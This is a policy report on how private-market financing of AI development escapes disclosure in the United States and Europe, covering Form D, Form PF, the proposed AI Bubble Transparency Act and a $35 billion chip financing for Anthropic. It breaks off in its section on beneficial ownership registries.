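# Disclosure rules for AI development financed through private markets

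## How private money pays for AI, and what regulators cannot see

In private markets, companies raise money by selling shares or debt to selected investors instead of the general public. A company listed on a US stock exchange has to publish audited accounts every year and report major events within days, while a private company can limit nearly all of this information to its investors.

Most of the money behind advanced artificial intelligence (AI) has come through private markets. Venture funds buy stakes in young companies. Private credit, meaning loans from investment funds and insurers instead of banks or public bond markets, pays for data centres. Cloud companies invest in the same AI developers that rent machines from them. Many of these deals run through a special purpose vehicle (SPV), a separate legal entity set up for a single purpose, such as pooling investors into one shareholding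 or owning one data centre.

Politicians and central bankers spent much of 2026 complaining that they could not follow this money. In January, Senator Elizabeth Warren and three other Senate Democrats asked the US Treasury to investigate the debt behind AI, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urged by Warren to Probe 'Opaque' Data Center Financings* (2026). In August, Gomes (2026) wrote in *The Fed doesn't know who's financing the $3 trillion AI boom* that the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, could not follow it either. The Fed published its first close look at data centre borrowing in November. The policy question is what regulators should require of investors, developers and compute sellers (the chip makers, cloud companies and data centre operators that sell or rent the hardware).

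### From a pension fund to a training run

When a teachers' pension fund commits money to a venture fund, the commitment is often public, because many US states require their pension funds to publish which funds they invest in and how much they have committed. The same states commonly let them withhold the names of the companies those funds invest in.

The manager of the venture fund, which US law calls a private fund adviser, knows which companies receive the fund's money. An adviser that runs only venture funds must file a short annual form with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. The form gives each fund's gross assets and the approximate share of the fund that foreign investors hold, but it does not list the companies in which the fund has invested.

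Shares in the best-known AI developers are hard to get, so a venture fund may buy them through a special-purpose vehicle (SPV) organised by another firm. The organiser knows who invested in the SPV, but the developer sees only the SPV's name. Sometimes one SPV buys into another, and then quite possibly no one has a complete list of the investors.

A private AI developer that sells shares to investors may have to file a brief notice of the sale with the SEC. It spends heavily on computing but does not publish accounts, so outsiders learn about that spending from leaks, press releases or the filings of the companies it pays.

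AI developers usually rent chips from a cloud company, which knows each developer's monthly bill and how many chips it used. A listed cloud company reports its total revenue and large commitments, but rarely one customer's account, and it has seldom had to tell an authority what a particular customer bought.

Pension funds' investments in AI data centers are also combined with a great deal of borrowed money. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that a 200-megawatt campus for training AI costs about $8.2 billion. Five technology companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) spent about $97 billion on capital projects in 2020 and over $400 billion in 2025. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that they will spend more than $800 billion in 2026, exceeding their combined operating cash flow for the first time, so they bring in outside investors and lenders. Typically,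 a cloud company signs a long lease on a building owned by a special-purpose vehicle (SPV). Infrastructure and private equity funds provide the equity, and banks and private credit funds lend the rest against the expected rent. The SPV's lenders see its accounts, but a regulator may see only the parts of the financing held by institutions it already supervises.

About two thirds of the campus's cost is computing equipment, and much of that goes to a chip maker. The chip maker knows how many chips it sold and to whom, but not necessarily who ends up using them. It needs export licences for sales to some countries. Chip makers also help customers pay for chips. *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), an account of the Fed's November findings in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes chip makers that guarantee the resale value of chips pledged as collateral, so that smaller companies can borrow to buy them.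 Often the chip maker also takes a stake in the customer. A dollar that a chip maker invests in a developer, and that the developer spends on chips, appears once as an investment and once as a sale. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that this circular financing makes real demand for AI hard to gauge.

The dollar ultimately pays for a training run, the computation that produces an AI model or trains it further. A computer runs examples through the model, measures how wrong the output is, adjusts the numbers inside the model slightly and repeats this an enormous number of times. Each arithmetic operation on real numbers, such as multiplying 3.1 by 0.27, is a FLOP, and the total number of FLOPs measures the size of the run. Under current US state laws, a frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations.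 A billion people doing one sum a second would need about three billion years to do that many. The developer knows the total for its run, but the pension fund, seven steps back, does not. The cloud company could estimate it from the chips and hours it billed, but it can't easily tell a training run from the work of answering users' questions.

### How a very large company stays private

Under the US Securities Act of 1933, a company that sells securities must register the sale and publish a prospectus, unless an exemption applies. Section 4(a)(2) exempts private placements, which are sales that involve no public offering. Because "public offering" is a vague phrase, the SEC wrote Regulation D, a set of conditions that make a sale safe from challenge. Its most commonly used rule lets a company raise any amount from any number of accredited investors, meaning institutions, and individuals above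 a set income or wealth, on the theory that they can look after themselves. OpenAI raised $122 billion in a single round in the first quarter of 2026, according to KPMG's *Venture Pulse* (2026), and a round of that size needs in principle no more paperwork than one of $2 million.

A company that raises money privately under Regulation D must file Form D within 15 days of the first sale. It states how much it is offering, how much it has sold and to how many investors, and names its directors and executives. It does not name the investors, give the price per share or attach financial statements, and it may decline to state its revenue. A company that relies directly on Section 4(a)(2), without Regulation D, files nothing.

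Even if every share sale is exempt from registration, a company may have to report publicly once enough people hold its shares. Section 12(g) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 used to require a company with 500 shareholders of record to report like a listed one. Facebook ran into that limit as its employees and early backers sold shares, and Venture Capital Journal's *The “Facebook Problem,” Secondary Market Trading and the 500 Shareholder Rule* treats its stock market listing as inevitable, whatever Mark Zuckerberg preferred. Congress raised the limit in 2012 through the JOBS Act. According to the SEC's explanation of its rule changes, a company with more than $10 million in assets must now register within 120 days of the end of its financial year if its shares are held of record by 2,000 persons, or by 500 who are not accredited investors. Employees who received their shares as pay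 no longer count.

The limit applies to holders "of record." The law firm Gibson Dunn points out that these are the persons or entities on the company's share register, and that their number can differ from the number of beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own the shares. An SPV counts as one holder. If 2,000 accredited investors buy a developer's shares directly, they bring it under the rule, but if they buy through 20 SPVs of 100 investors each, the register shows only 20 holders. Under the SEC's anti-evasion rule, the people behind a vehicle count individually if the company knows, or has reason to know, that the arrangement exists mainly to get round the limit. But that rule is hard to apply because an SPV nearly always has some other purpose, such as sparing the developer from dealing with a hundred small shareholders.

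The largest developers have mostly been able to choose whether to go public. According to the data firm PitchBook (2026), OpenAI had raised $181.9 billion of venture money by June 2026, at a last known valuation of $852 billion, and Anthropic had raised $124.3 billion. Anthropic was still private then but has since listed its shares. Some critics want to undo the 2012 changes. Strauss and O'Reilly (2025), in *AI Isn’t a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*, propose counting the investors behind each special purpose vehicle (SPV).

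### How much money, and how well anyone can count it

AI companies took 82.7%, or about $427 billion, of the $515.8 billion that venture investors put into US companies in the first three quarters of 2026 (Dominguez, 2026, *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%*). A handful of rounds account for much of it. KPMG found that five US companies took $188.6 billion in the first quarter alone, and Anthropic raised $65 billion in a second-quarter round (James, 2026, *GenAI funding falls in Q2 2026*). Worldwide AI funding fell from $242 billion in the first quarter to $102 billion in the third, according to data from Crunchbase collected in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI investment ticker*.

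All of these numbers come from commercial data firms, and they disagree. James puts OpenAI's record round at $120 billion, while KPMG puts it at $122 billion. For the second quarter, James counts about $70 billion for companies that build generative AI applications, while the Crunchbase-based estimate for AI as a whole is about twice that. Both estimates could be right, since each firm chooses its own definition of AI. There is no official statistic to check them against, and Form D could not supply one because it has no field for what the money is for.

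Debt is now the larger flow, and the Fed's November report has the best figures for it. Companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt tied to advanced computing in 2026 by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023 (Lichtenberg, *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, 2026). This debt made up about 31% of investment-grade bond issuance outside finance, up from less than 6%. The Fed puts the outstanding public debt at more than $1.1 trillion and says that private credit makes the full total harder to measure. The $680 billion includes private securities that large institutions can trade among themselves but excludes Section 4(a)(2) placements, for which companies file no notice (EconoTimes, *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026*, 2026). The true figure is therefore higher by an unknown amount.

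Companies have also made commitments that do not yet count as debt. At Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle, the Fed found more than $1 trillion in signed leases that had not begun. It also found more than $2 trillion in two other kinds of commitment: contracts that oblige the buyer to pay whether or not it uses the service, and guarantees to make up the difference if an asset loses value. The Fed cautions that these sums are undiscounted and not comparable with debt; a guarantee costs nothing unless the asset loses value. Still, the Bank of England arrived at a similar order of magnitude, just over $4 trillion including debt, EconoTimes reports. The Fed could probably produce its figures because all seven companies are listed, and accounting rules require listed companies to disclose commitments of this kind. The other side of those contracts is much harder to see.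 Fed Governor Michael Barr, whom Lichtenberg quotes, warned that opacity can deepen a sell-off because "it is hard to know where risk resides."

### Three reasons for wanting reports

People who call for more disclosure about AI often want quite different things from it, as the $8.2 billion campus shows.

A financial stability official would ask how much the SPV that owns the campus has borrowed, from whom, when the loans fall due and who pays if the tenant leaves, because losses can spread to other institutions. By the Fed's count, the biggest US banking groups have nearly $1 trillion at stake, including exposure to utilities and private credit vehicles as well as large technology firms, data centre developers and AI-related SPVs. Life insurers and high-yield bond funds hold some of the riskier slices of data centre debt. *AI's never-before-seen capital grab* (Brown, 2026) quotes Van Nieuwerburgh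 telling reporters that the risks "are coming to a pension fund near you." Totals by type of lender would provide much of what the official needs to track these risks. The official would not need to know which model the chips are training, or whether they are training one.

Investment totals are nearly useless to an official who worries about foreign influence. That official needs to know the beneficial owner behind each fund in the SPV, that person's government connections, and the rights that came with the money, such as a board seat, a view of technical plans or physical access to the building. The size of the stake is a poor guide to the risk, since a 2% investor who can inspect a developer's unreleased models may be a bigger concern than a passive investor with 20%. The concern already applies to the buildout, whose backers include sovereign wealth funds. Officials have related concerns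 about American money that helps foreign developers and about chips that end up somewhere other than where the seller sent them.

The financing hardly matters for the safety of the models. A safety regulator would want to know what the developer is training on the campus, how many operations the training uses, what dangerous abilities its tests have found, how well it guards the finished model against theft, and what has gone wrong so far. Financial data could help by giving early warning of a big training run. A developer has to secure its chips months ahead, so a very large computing contract is a sign that a run may be coming. The sign is unreliable because developers also use the same chips to serve customers and run smaller experiments.

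Strauss and O'Reilly would leave most of this last group of facts out of corporate filings. They argue that AI's risks come from ordinary commercial pressure, and that companies should disclose what is material, meaning what an investor would care about because it affects operations, customers and earnings. Courts and auditors already understand materiality, and existing filings have room for these disclosures. But some harms fall on people who own no shares. A developer whose model helps a stranger make a weapon may lose little money, or lose it years later, so a rule built on materiality could keep investors well informed without giving a safety regulator any useful information.

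### What a disclosure rule has to settle

Any disclosure rule has seven parts: who must file, what condition triggers the duty to file, what the report must contain, when it is due, who receives it, whether anyone checks it, and whether there is a penalty for breaking the rule. The two US rules that determine how private a company can stay differ on nearly all of these.

| Part | Form D | Registration under Section 12(g) |
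|---|---|---|
| Filer | The company selling securities | The company whose shares have spread too widely |
| Trigger | First sale under Regulation D | Over $10 million in assets, and 2,000 holders of record or 500 who are not accredited |
| Content | Sums offered and sold, number of investors, names of directors and executives | Audited accounts, business, risks, executive pay, large shareholders |
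| Timing | Within 15 days | Within 120 days of the financial year's end, then regular reports |
| Recipient | The SEC, which posts it online | The SEC, which posts it online |
| Checking | None as a matter of routine | An outside auditor, and periodic review by SEC staff |
| Penalty | Occasional fines; a court order can bar the company from using Regulation D again | Fines, and lawsuits by the SEC or by investors |

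The trigger for disclosure probably deserves the most care for AI. Lawmakers can tie it to revenue, spending, fund size or training compute, but each choice leaves someone out. A revenue trigger would exclude a developer that has raised $10 billion and sold nothing. A compute trigger would not cover a special-purpose vehicle (SPV), which trains no models, and a trigger based on fund size can cover a large fund with no AI holdings while missing a small vehicle that exists only to own shares in one developer. Who receives the disclosures matters nearly as much, because it limits what a rule can sensibly require. Developers may tell a regulator in confidence what they would go to court to keep from competitors. Asad Ramzanali of Vanderbilt favours broad disclosure. Vanderbilt Law School's *Congress Should Start Planning for a Potential AI Crash Now* summarises his proposals to prohibit large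 debt financings that do not disclose their true sources of capital and to require disclosure of every data centre deal. A bill in Congress, the AI Bubble Transparency Act, would use the reports that private fund advisers already file.

A disclosure rule should be judged by its results, because it can look sound in all seven parts and still achieve little. One measure is the compliance rate, the share of those obliged to report who do so fully and on time. An authority can easily count the reports it receives, but in private markets it may not know that a deal took place, which makes it much harder to work out how many reports were due.

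Another test of a rule is whether companies game it, by arranging their affairs or wording a report so as to satisfy the rule or stay outside it while defeating its purpose. Gaming is often legal, as the 20 SPVs on the share register would be in most circumstances, and it does not change the compliance rate. There is also some evidence that companies will pay a lot for a convenient structure. Meta financed most of its $30 billion Hyperion data centre through outside investors, and Brown reports Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate that this added more than $5 billion in borrowing costs over the life of the deal. Meta may have had several reasons, including shedding risk. But if a company will spend that much on the form of a deal, it can be expected to change the form when doing so lets it escape a filing rule.

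The third test is usefulness to oversight, meaning whether an authority has used the reports to detect or decide something it otherwise would not have. This is the hardest of the three to pass, and regulators publish the least evidence on it. The Fed's count of $3 trillion in commitments is a modest example of detection. As for decisions, the Fed's chair, Kevin Warsh, said in November that its staff had begun to model what would happen to the economy if AI disappoints.

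## Private fund reporting in the United States and a bill to add AI exposure

Private funds already report to the US government on Form PF, a confidential questionnaire created in response to the 2008 financial crisis. Before the crisis, an adviser with fewer than 15 clients did not have to register with the SEC. Each fund counted as one client, so a firm could manage billions of dollars in hedge funds while the SEC knew very little about it. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made most of these firms register. It also created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a committee of regulators that the Treasury Secretary chairs, and the Office of Financial Research (OFR), a Treasury office that gathers data for it. In 2011 the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees derivatives markets, adopted Form PF so that the council could judge whether a fund's failure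 might endanger its lenders.

That origin explains most of the form's gaps on AI. Its designers worried about borrowed money, so a venture fund that had borrowed nothing and put $5 billion into one AI developer would have seemed harmless to them.

### What a fund has to report

The instructions to the SEC's *Form PF* require a registered adviser to file if it and its affiliates manage at least $150 million in private funds on the last day of their financial year. Most advisers file once a year, within 120 days of the end of their financial year. Those with $1.5 billion or more in hedge funds file within 60 days of the end of each quarter. Those with $2 billion or more in private equity complete an extra section each year.

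Every filer reports each fund's assets, borrowing and performance, and the approximate share held by each type of investor, such as pension funds or sovereign wealth funds. Large hedge fund advisers also report the fund's exposure to each asset class, its main counterparties and how quickly its investors could withdraw their money. Large private equity advisers report mainly on debt, including what the companies they control owe and whether those companies have defaulted. Amendments in 2023 added detail on the fund's own borrowing and on clawbacks, which require managers or investors to return money the fund has already paid them, according to Vedder Price's *SEC Adopts Significant Amendments to Form PF Reporting Requirements*.

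Private credit funds have no section of their own. In SIFMA's *Joint Trades Private Credit Letter* (2026), five trade associations told the SEC and CFTC that their members typically report these funds as hedge funds or private equity funds, depending on each fund's terms and structure. Two funds that hold the same data centre loan can therefore answer different questions about it at different intervals.

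An adviser could hold shares in OpenAI, or lend to a data centre that OpenAI rents, and complete the current form without naming OpenAI. Most of the names on the form are those of the fund's lenders and trading counterparties, because a failing fund would hurt them. A private equity adviser has to name a portfolio company only if the fund controls it and it is a financial business, such as an insurer. Advisers report other holdings by industry, and the official classification has no category for AI. A chip designer usually counts as semiconductor manufacturing, a model developer probably as software publishing, and a vehicle that leases out chips as equipment rental. A total of those categories would include many holdings unrelated to AI.

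In 2024 the two agencies adopted amendments that would require more disclosure about large hedge funds, though no adviser has to follow them yet. Advisers to these funds would have to identify the issuer of any holding above 5% of the fund's net assets or $1 billion. If this item remains after the current rewrite of the form, it is the one most likely to reveal an AI developer's name, but it would not apply to venture or private equity funds.

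Even the amounts can go unreported when a fund invests through layers of vehicles. An adviser may disregard its fund's equity stakes in other private funds, so if a hedge fund buys into another firm's SPV that holds a developer's shares, the hedge fund's adviser can leave the stake out of most answers. For other entities, the adviser has to look through to the underlying assets only if a question specifically calls for it, or if the entity exists mainly to hold assets or borrow as part of the fund's own investing.

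Congress made the filings confidential because a rival that knew how much a hedge fund had borrowed, and how soon its lenders could demand repayment, could trade against it and perhaps cause the failure that regulators want to prevent. Dodd-Frank exempts the filings from freedom of information requests, although the agencies publish totals. Congress itself can obtain the filings only by agreeing to keep them confidential.

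The European Union requires fund managers to name more of their holdings than the United States does. Under the Alternative Investment Fund Managers Directive of 2011, managers report to their national regulator using a template called Annex IV, quarterly, half-yearly or annually depending on their size and the type of fund. They list each fund's five most important instruments and identify the unlisted companies it controls. A manager whose fund had a large direct stake in an AI developer would probably have to name the developer. American managers who market a fund to European investors file the same template for that fund, so a regulator in Luxembourg may have information about an American fund that the SEC lacks. A 2024 revision of the directive removes the limit to main instruments, and the new reporting is due to start in 2027. These filings are also confidential, and small managers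 file a less detailed version.

### The AI money outside the form

Many investors who fund AI developers never file Form PF, because advisers that run only venture funds are exempt whatever their size. Some of the largest venture firms have registered with the SEC anyway, as Andreessen Horowitz did in 2019, because the exemption limits what a fund may buy. Even their filings contain little. The form's definition of a private equity fund excludes venture funds, as Mondaq's *SEC adopts reporting obligations for advisers to private funds* explains, so the extra section for large private equity advisers does not apply to these firms.

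Family offices, which manage one family's wealth, do not count as investment advisers under US law. Archegos Capital Management, a family office, never had to file private fund reports, and its collapse in 2021 cost its banks more than $10 billion. Sovereign wealth funds invest their own government's money and corporations invest their shareholders' money, so neither is in the business of advising private funds. A bank or insurer that lends from its own balance sheet is not in that business either.

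No official statistic divides AI funding among these groups, and the commercial data firms count nearly all of it as venture investment. OpenAI said in February 2026 that Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank would supply $110 billion of what became its $122 billion round, although some of Amazon's money depends on later conditions. That $110 billion is roughly a quarter of the $427 billion or so that Dominguez counted for US AI companies in the first three quarters of the year. Corporate investors' full share must be higher, because they also took part in other rounds. The remaining $317 billion came from venture firms, sovereign funds, family offices, more corporations, and hedge and private equity firms that do file. Sovereign funds seldom publish the size of a single stake and family offices almost never do, so any finer split would be a guess.

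Form PF doesn't cover much of the debt either. By October 2026, companies had borrowed more than $680 billion that year for advanced computing, but the form could cover only the debt that private funds bought. The usual buyers of investment-grade bonds are insurers, mutual funds and pension funds.

### Four postponements and a higher threshold

The amendments that the CFTC and SEC adopted in February 2024 would require more detail on strategies, counterparties and concentrated holdings. They were meant to give FSOC a clearer view of systemic risk and improve the SEC's oversight of advisers. The agencies moved the compliance deadline from March 12, 2025 to June 12, then to October 1, and then to October 1, 2026, as Deloitte's *SEC Chairman Announces Further Extension of Compliance Date* (2026) recounts. On August 31, 2026, they moved it again, to July 1, 2027.

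By then the SEC and CFTC had proposed to undo part of the rule. Their April 2026 proposal would raise the filing threshold from $150 million to $1 billion, and the threshold for large hedge fund advisers from $1.5 billion to $10 billion, according to the SEC's *Proposed Amendments to Form PF* (2026). Private equity advisers would no longer have to file quarterly reports of certain events, and large hedge fund advisers would have fewer emergencies to report as they happen. The proposal would also cut back the duty to look through to the assets of entities that a fund owns, and AI finance relies heavily on such entities.

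Paul Atkins, the SEC's chair, says that earlier amendments burdened advisers, often "without a commensurate benefit to regulators' use of the collected data" (Orrick, 2026). Even the 2011 form took an average of nearly 53 hours per filing, by official estimate. The agencies estimate that the $1 billion threshold would exempt nearly half of current filers, but the SEC expects the form to still cover a significant percentage of the assets, because large firms hold most of them. Fund managers had also pressed for a rewrite, most directly in the Managed Funds Association's *MFA Letter with Recommendations for Revamping Form PF* (2025). According to Latham & Watkins' *SEC and CFTC Further Extend Compliance Date* (2026), the agencies approved the latest delay because advisers would otherwise spend money this year on reporting items that the agencies may soon delete.

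The loss of the smaller filers probably matters little to an official who wants to know whether hedge funds endanger banks, but it may matter more for AI. A registered adviser running nine SPVs, each with $100 million of shares in AI developers, would stop filing under the proposal, and losing its $900 million would barely lower the percentage of assets covered. Supporters of wider disclosure also dispute that regulators already see enough. Maya Jenkins of Americans for Financial Reform, an advocacy group, argues in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren and Blumenthal Introduce the AI Bubble Transparency Act* (2026) that private funds can hide self-dealing and excessive borrowing from regulators as well as the public.

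Private credit is a partial exception to the retreat. In its announcement of the proposal, reproduced by RegAlert (2026), the SEC promises a way to identify funds active in private credit, and the agencies asked whether the form should have a section for them. SIFMA and the other trade associations oppose a new section because it would require costly system changes. They suggest a few extra questions instead. An adviser would report the share of a fund's net assets in its five largest loans, whether defaults exceed 5%, the average life and credit quality of the loans, and any industry that accounts for at least 5% of net assets or $1 billion. These questions would improve on the present form for AI lending. If a fund had put 40% of its assets into loans to data centres, an examiner would see the concentration and have a reason to ask about it.

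The associations' other argument, that regulators already collect most of what they need, is weaker. It relies repeatedly on two questions in the 2024 version of the form, which filers need not use until July 2027. Filers would choose a strategy, such as direct lending or venture debt, so that regulators could sort the other answers by strategy. The letter also cites Atkins and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said in April that they saw no systemic risk in private credit, and a 2023 Fed analysis that found the funds' vulnerabilities limited. But companies issued about five times as much AI-related debt in 2026 by October as in all of 2023, so the Fed's analysis describes a different market. The letter cites a 2025 paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston as finding that private credit lowers risk to the financial system, but the paper also warned that banks' credit lines to these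 funds expose the banks indirectly to riskier borrowers.

### How good the filings are, and who uses them

The SEC does not appear to publish a compliance rate for Form PF, but some advisers have gone years without filing it. In 2018 the SEC fined 13 of them $75,000 each. Registered advisers list their private funds on a separate public form, so the SEC can find missing filers by checking that form against Form PF filings. It has no such list for vehicles whose organisers never registered.

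Filers may use their own methods of valuation and measurement, provided they apply them consistently and their figures agree with those they give investors. *Gauging Form PF* (2015), an OFR working paper by Flood, Monin and Bandyopadhyay, found that the form's measurements were loose enough for funds with quite different risks to report similar ones, so even an honest filing can mislead its reader.

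Under the rules as written, splitting up a business does not help an adviser stay below a threshold, because the adviser must combine parallel funds and count its affiliates' funds as its own unless it operates separately from them. Advisers have more room to stay below the $150 million and $2 billion thresholds through timing, since those tests use only assets on the last day of the financial year, while the hedge fund test uses every month-end in a quarter. It is unclear whether many advisers keep their assets just below a threshold, but their public filings would allow a partial test.

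The best evidence that anyone uses Form PF data concerns hedge funds. When trading in US government bonds seized up in March 2020, regulators wanted to know whether hedge funds had made it worse. *Hedge Fund Treasury Trading and Funding Fragility* (Kruttli, Monin, Petrasek and Watugala, 2021) used Form PF filings to show that the average hedge fund in that market cut its exposure by close to a fifth that month. The OFR and the Fed now track hedge fund borrowing with the same data, and the SEC and CFTC use it in examinations and investigations, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Proposes Narrowing Hedge Fund Reporting Requirements* (2026).

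There seems to be no comparable work on AI. Most funds file annually, so their answers can be up to 16 months old when the next filing arrives, and none of the answers is labeled as AI-related.

### The AI Bubble Transparency Act

Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal's *AI Bubble Transparency Act* would require the OFR's director, within 180 days of enactment, to order financial companies to report their exposure to debt and shares connected to AI. The order would cover companies including banks, insurers and private credit funds. The bill would not amend Form PF, although the OFR could still draw on the Form PF filings it receives. In January, Warren and her colleagues had asked Bessent to begin such an inquiry under the OFR's existing powers. According to the Senate Banking Committee, the Treasury did not confirm that it would, and the bill would make the inquiry mandatory.

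For each loan or bond, a financial company would report the type of instrument, the amount, the issuer or counterparty, the interest rate, the term and the collateral. It would also report which part of the AI industry the borrower is in, the borrower's annual revenue and net income, its market value if it has one, and its total debt and other liabilities, including those off its balance sheet.

That last item is the most ambitious. Such liabilities include leases that have not begun and some promises to support an SPV that the company does not control. The bill requires the lender to report the figure, but it is the borrower who knows it. A lender to Meta or Oracle could take much of it from published accounts, while a lender to a private data centre company would have to ask the borrower and often could not check the answer.

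The list for shares is shorter. It covers the type of instrument, the size of the stake and the same facts about the company's finances, but omits the company's name, which the list for credit includes. Without the name, nobody could add up the financial system's exposure to OpenAI. The director could add the name to the list under a clause that allows any other information necessary to evaluate exposure.

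The bill uses the definition of artificial intelligence in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 and covers chip makers, data centres, cloud companies, model developers and data infrastructure. It does not specify how to treat a company that does only part of its business in AI. On a literal reading, a bank that owns a Microsoft bond would count the bond's full value as AI exposure, though Microsoft sold software for decades before the AI boom. The OFR's total could vary by trillions of dollars depending on how it treated such companies.

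Dodd-Frank broadly defines a financial company as one organised under US law whose business is mainly financial. Venture and private credit funds organised in Delaware would probably meet that definition, so the bill would cover much of the money that Form PF misses. It would not cover Amazon and Nvidia, because finance is not their main business. Foreign sovereign funds and funds organised in the Cayman Islands would most likely also be excluded, because they are not organised under US law.

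The director could choose to exempt small financial companies, including banks with less than $10 billion in assets and companies with less than $500 million of AI exposure. The OFR would need to write these exemptions carefully because the bill has no rule for adding affiliated funds together. If the OFR did not supply one, a manager with five funds that each held $450 million of data centre loans might keep all $2.25 billion out of the count.

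If a company failed to report, the director would have to use the OFR's existing subpoena power to compel it. Within a year of enactment, FSOC's chair would publish a report on the size of the exposure, how a fall in AI investments could spread through the financial system, and indirect exposure through loans between financial companies. The council would also send regulators and Congress recommendations for changes. If the OFR took its full 180 days to issue the order, the filing, analysis and council's work would all have to fit into the remaining six months. The bill does not require the OFR to repeat the exercise, and the market has grown so fast that the findings would soon be out of date.

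By the same one-year deadline, the OFR would give the unredacted data to the chairs and senior minority members of the Senate and House committees that oversee finance. The bill does not extend Form PF's confidentiality agreement to this data. Lenders could reasonably object, because the data would include the interest rate and collateral on individual private loans. The sponsors would presumably reply that Congress has waited since January for the Treasury to act.

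Hilary Allen, a law professor at American University who supports the bill, stresses the danger of financial institutions borrowing to buy AI-related shares and debt. The listed fields only partly capture this risk, because they cover how much the AI company has borrowed but not how much the investor borrowed to buy the shares or make the loan. For a private fund, the OFR could look up the investor's borrowing on Form PF. This is one reason the two collections would work better together, and why a higher Form PF threshold would weaken both.

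The bill, S. 4743, went to the Senate Banking Committee on June 10, 2026, according to the U.S. Senate record. Both sponsors are Democrats, and Republicans hold the Senate majority. The bill will lapse unless both houses pass it before this Congress ends in January 2027.

### One chip financing under both sets of rules

In June 2026 the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone completed a $35 billion financing package to pay for chips for Anthropic. Apollo (2026) calls it the largest private financing ever executed. According to The Paypers' *Apollo and Blackstone close USD 35 billion chip financing deal for Anthropic*, Atlas SP Partners, an Apollo business, formed a special-purpose vehicle (SPV) to raise the money and buy tensor processing units, AI chips that Broadcom produces with Google. The SPV leases the chips to Anthropic, and the rent supports the payments to lenders. The loan is therefore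 not on Anthropic's balance sheet, as The Next Web's *Apollo and Blackstone shop a $36bn debt deal* (2026) pointed out shortly before the deal closed.

The debt has three layers: about $6 billion in senior A1 notes, $24–25 billion in senior A2 notes and $4.5 billion in junior B notes, which take the first losses. These figures come from SentiSense's *Apollo and Blackstone Provide $35B Chip Financing for Anthropic AI Expansion*, an automated summary, and are best treated as approximate. Broadcom has agreed to cover the interest on the A1 and A2 notes if Anthropic's payments fall short. Wells Fargo, BNP Paribas, Citi and UBS arranged the A1 notes, while Goldman Sachs, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley placed the A2 notes with investors. Roughly half of the whole package went to other investors, according to TradeInformer's *Apollo leads $35 billion Broadcom AI financing tied to Anthropic expansion*.

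The parties have not published who holds the notes or how much each holder owns, so the table shows what each kind of holder would report if it owned some.

| Party | On Form PF | Under the AI Bubble Transparency Act |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's private funds | Each fund's size, borrowing and types of investor; in some cases an industry total | Amount, rate, term, collateral and the SPV's name, if the fund is organised in the US |
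| Apollo's own balance sheet and its insurer, Athene | Nothing | The same loan details, for US companies |
| Blackstone's credit and insurance business | Fund totals for its private funds; almost nothing for accounts it manages for insurers | The same loan details, from each US fund or insurer that owns notes |
| Large US banks | Nothing | The same loan details |
| Foreign sovereign funds and insurers | Nothing | Probably nothing |
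| The SPV | Nothing in its own right | Probably nothing, since it owns chips and a lease rather than debt or shares |
| Broadcom | Nothing | Nothing |

Other regulators already see some of this. Large US banks give the Fed confidential details of individual corporate loans. US life insurers list each bond they own in annual statements to state regulators, and business development companies, a type of fund that lends to private businesses, publish every loan they hold. These records would probably name the SPV, not Anthropic, as the borrower, and no one is responsible for combining them.

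The bill would give the OFR that job. Its staff could sort the reports by counterparty, find the SPV and add up the notes. The $500 million exemption would exclude fewer holdings than it might seem to, because it depends on a company's total AI exposure. An insurer with $50 million of these notes and $2 billion of other data centre debt would have to report both. The total would still fall short of $35 billion because it would leave out foreign and exempt holders. It might also be ambiguous, because the lenders will pay out the money over several years and the bill does not specify whether "size of the exposure" means what they have lent so far or what they have promised.

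Neither collection has a field for Broadcom's promise to cover interest, although the promise shifts part of the risk on about $30 billion of notes to a chip company. Broadcom is listed, so it must disclose significant guarantees in its accounts, but these may show only a total for all such deals. More such deals are likely. In a joint announcement with Broadcom and Blackstone, Apollo (2026) described the package as the start of a platform for more than 20 gigawatts of computing capacity by 2028. The first $35 billion pays for slightly more than one gigawatt, so the full plan could require about $700 billion at the same price.

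The lenders' reports would also omit how Anthropic uses the chips, which Apollo says are for both training and inference (answering users). Form PF shows a fund's backers only as percentages by type, and reports under the bill would not show them at all. An official working on foreign influence could not learn from either source which people ultimately own the companies that invest in the funds.

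## Beneficial ownership registries in Britain, the EU and the United States

A beneficial ownership registry is a government record of the people who ultimately own or control companies. Britain opened its registry in 2016, EU members built theirs over the next few years, and the United States began collecting reports in 2024. In August 2026 the US Treasury permanently exempted American companies and announced that it would delete the reports they had filed.

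### Who counts as an owner

The company normally files the report. It must look for anyone who meets an ownership test, usually 25% of the shares or votes, or a control test, which covers people who direct the company by other means, such as a right to appoint most of its board. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, caps the ownership threshold at 25%, and most countries have chosen that maximum.

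| | Britain | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership line | More than 25% | More than 25% in most countries; 25% or more from July 2027 | 25% or more |
| If nobody reaches the line | The company may declare that it has no such person | The company names its senior managers | The company names its senior officers in any case |
| Who must file now | Nearly all companies | Companies and many trusts | Some foreign companies registered in a US state |
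| Who may look | Anyone, free of charge | Authorities, firms that must check their customers, and people with a legitimate interest | Authorised agencies |
| Who checks | The registrar verifies identities | National registrars; banks report discrepancies | Nobody as a matter of routine |

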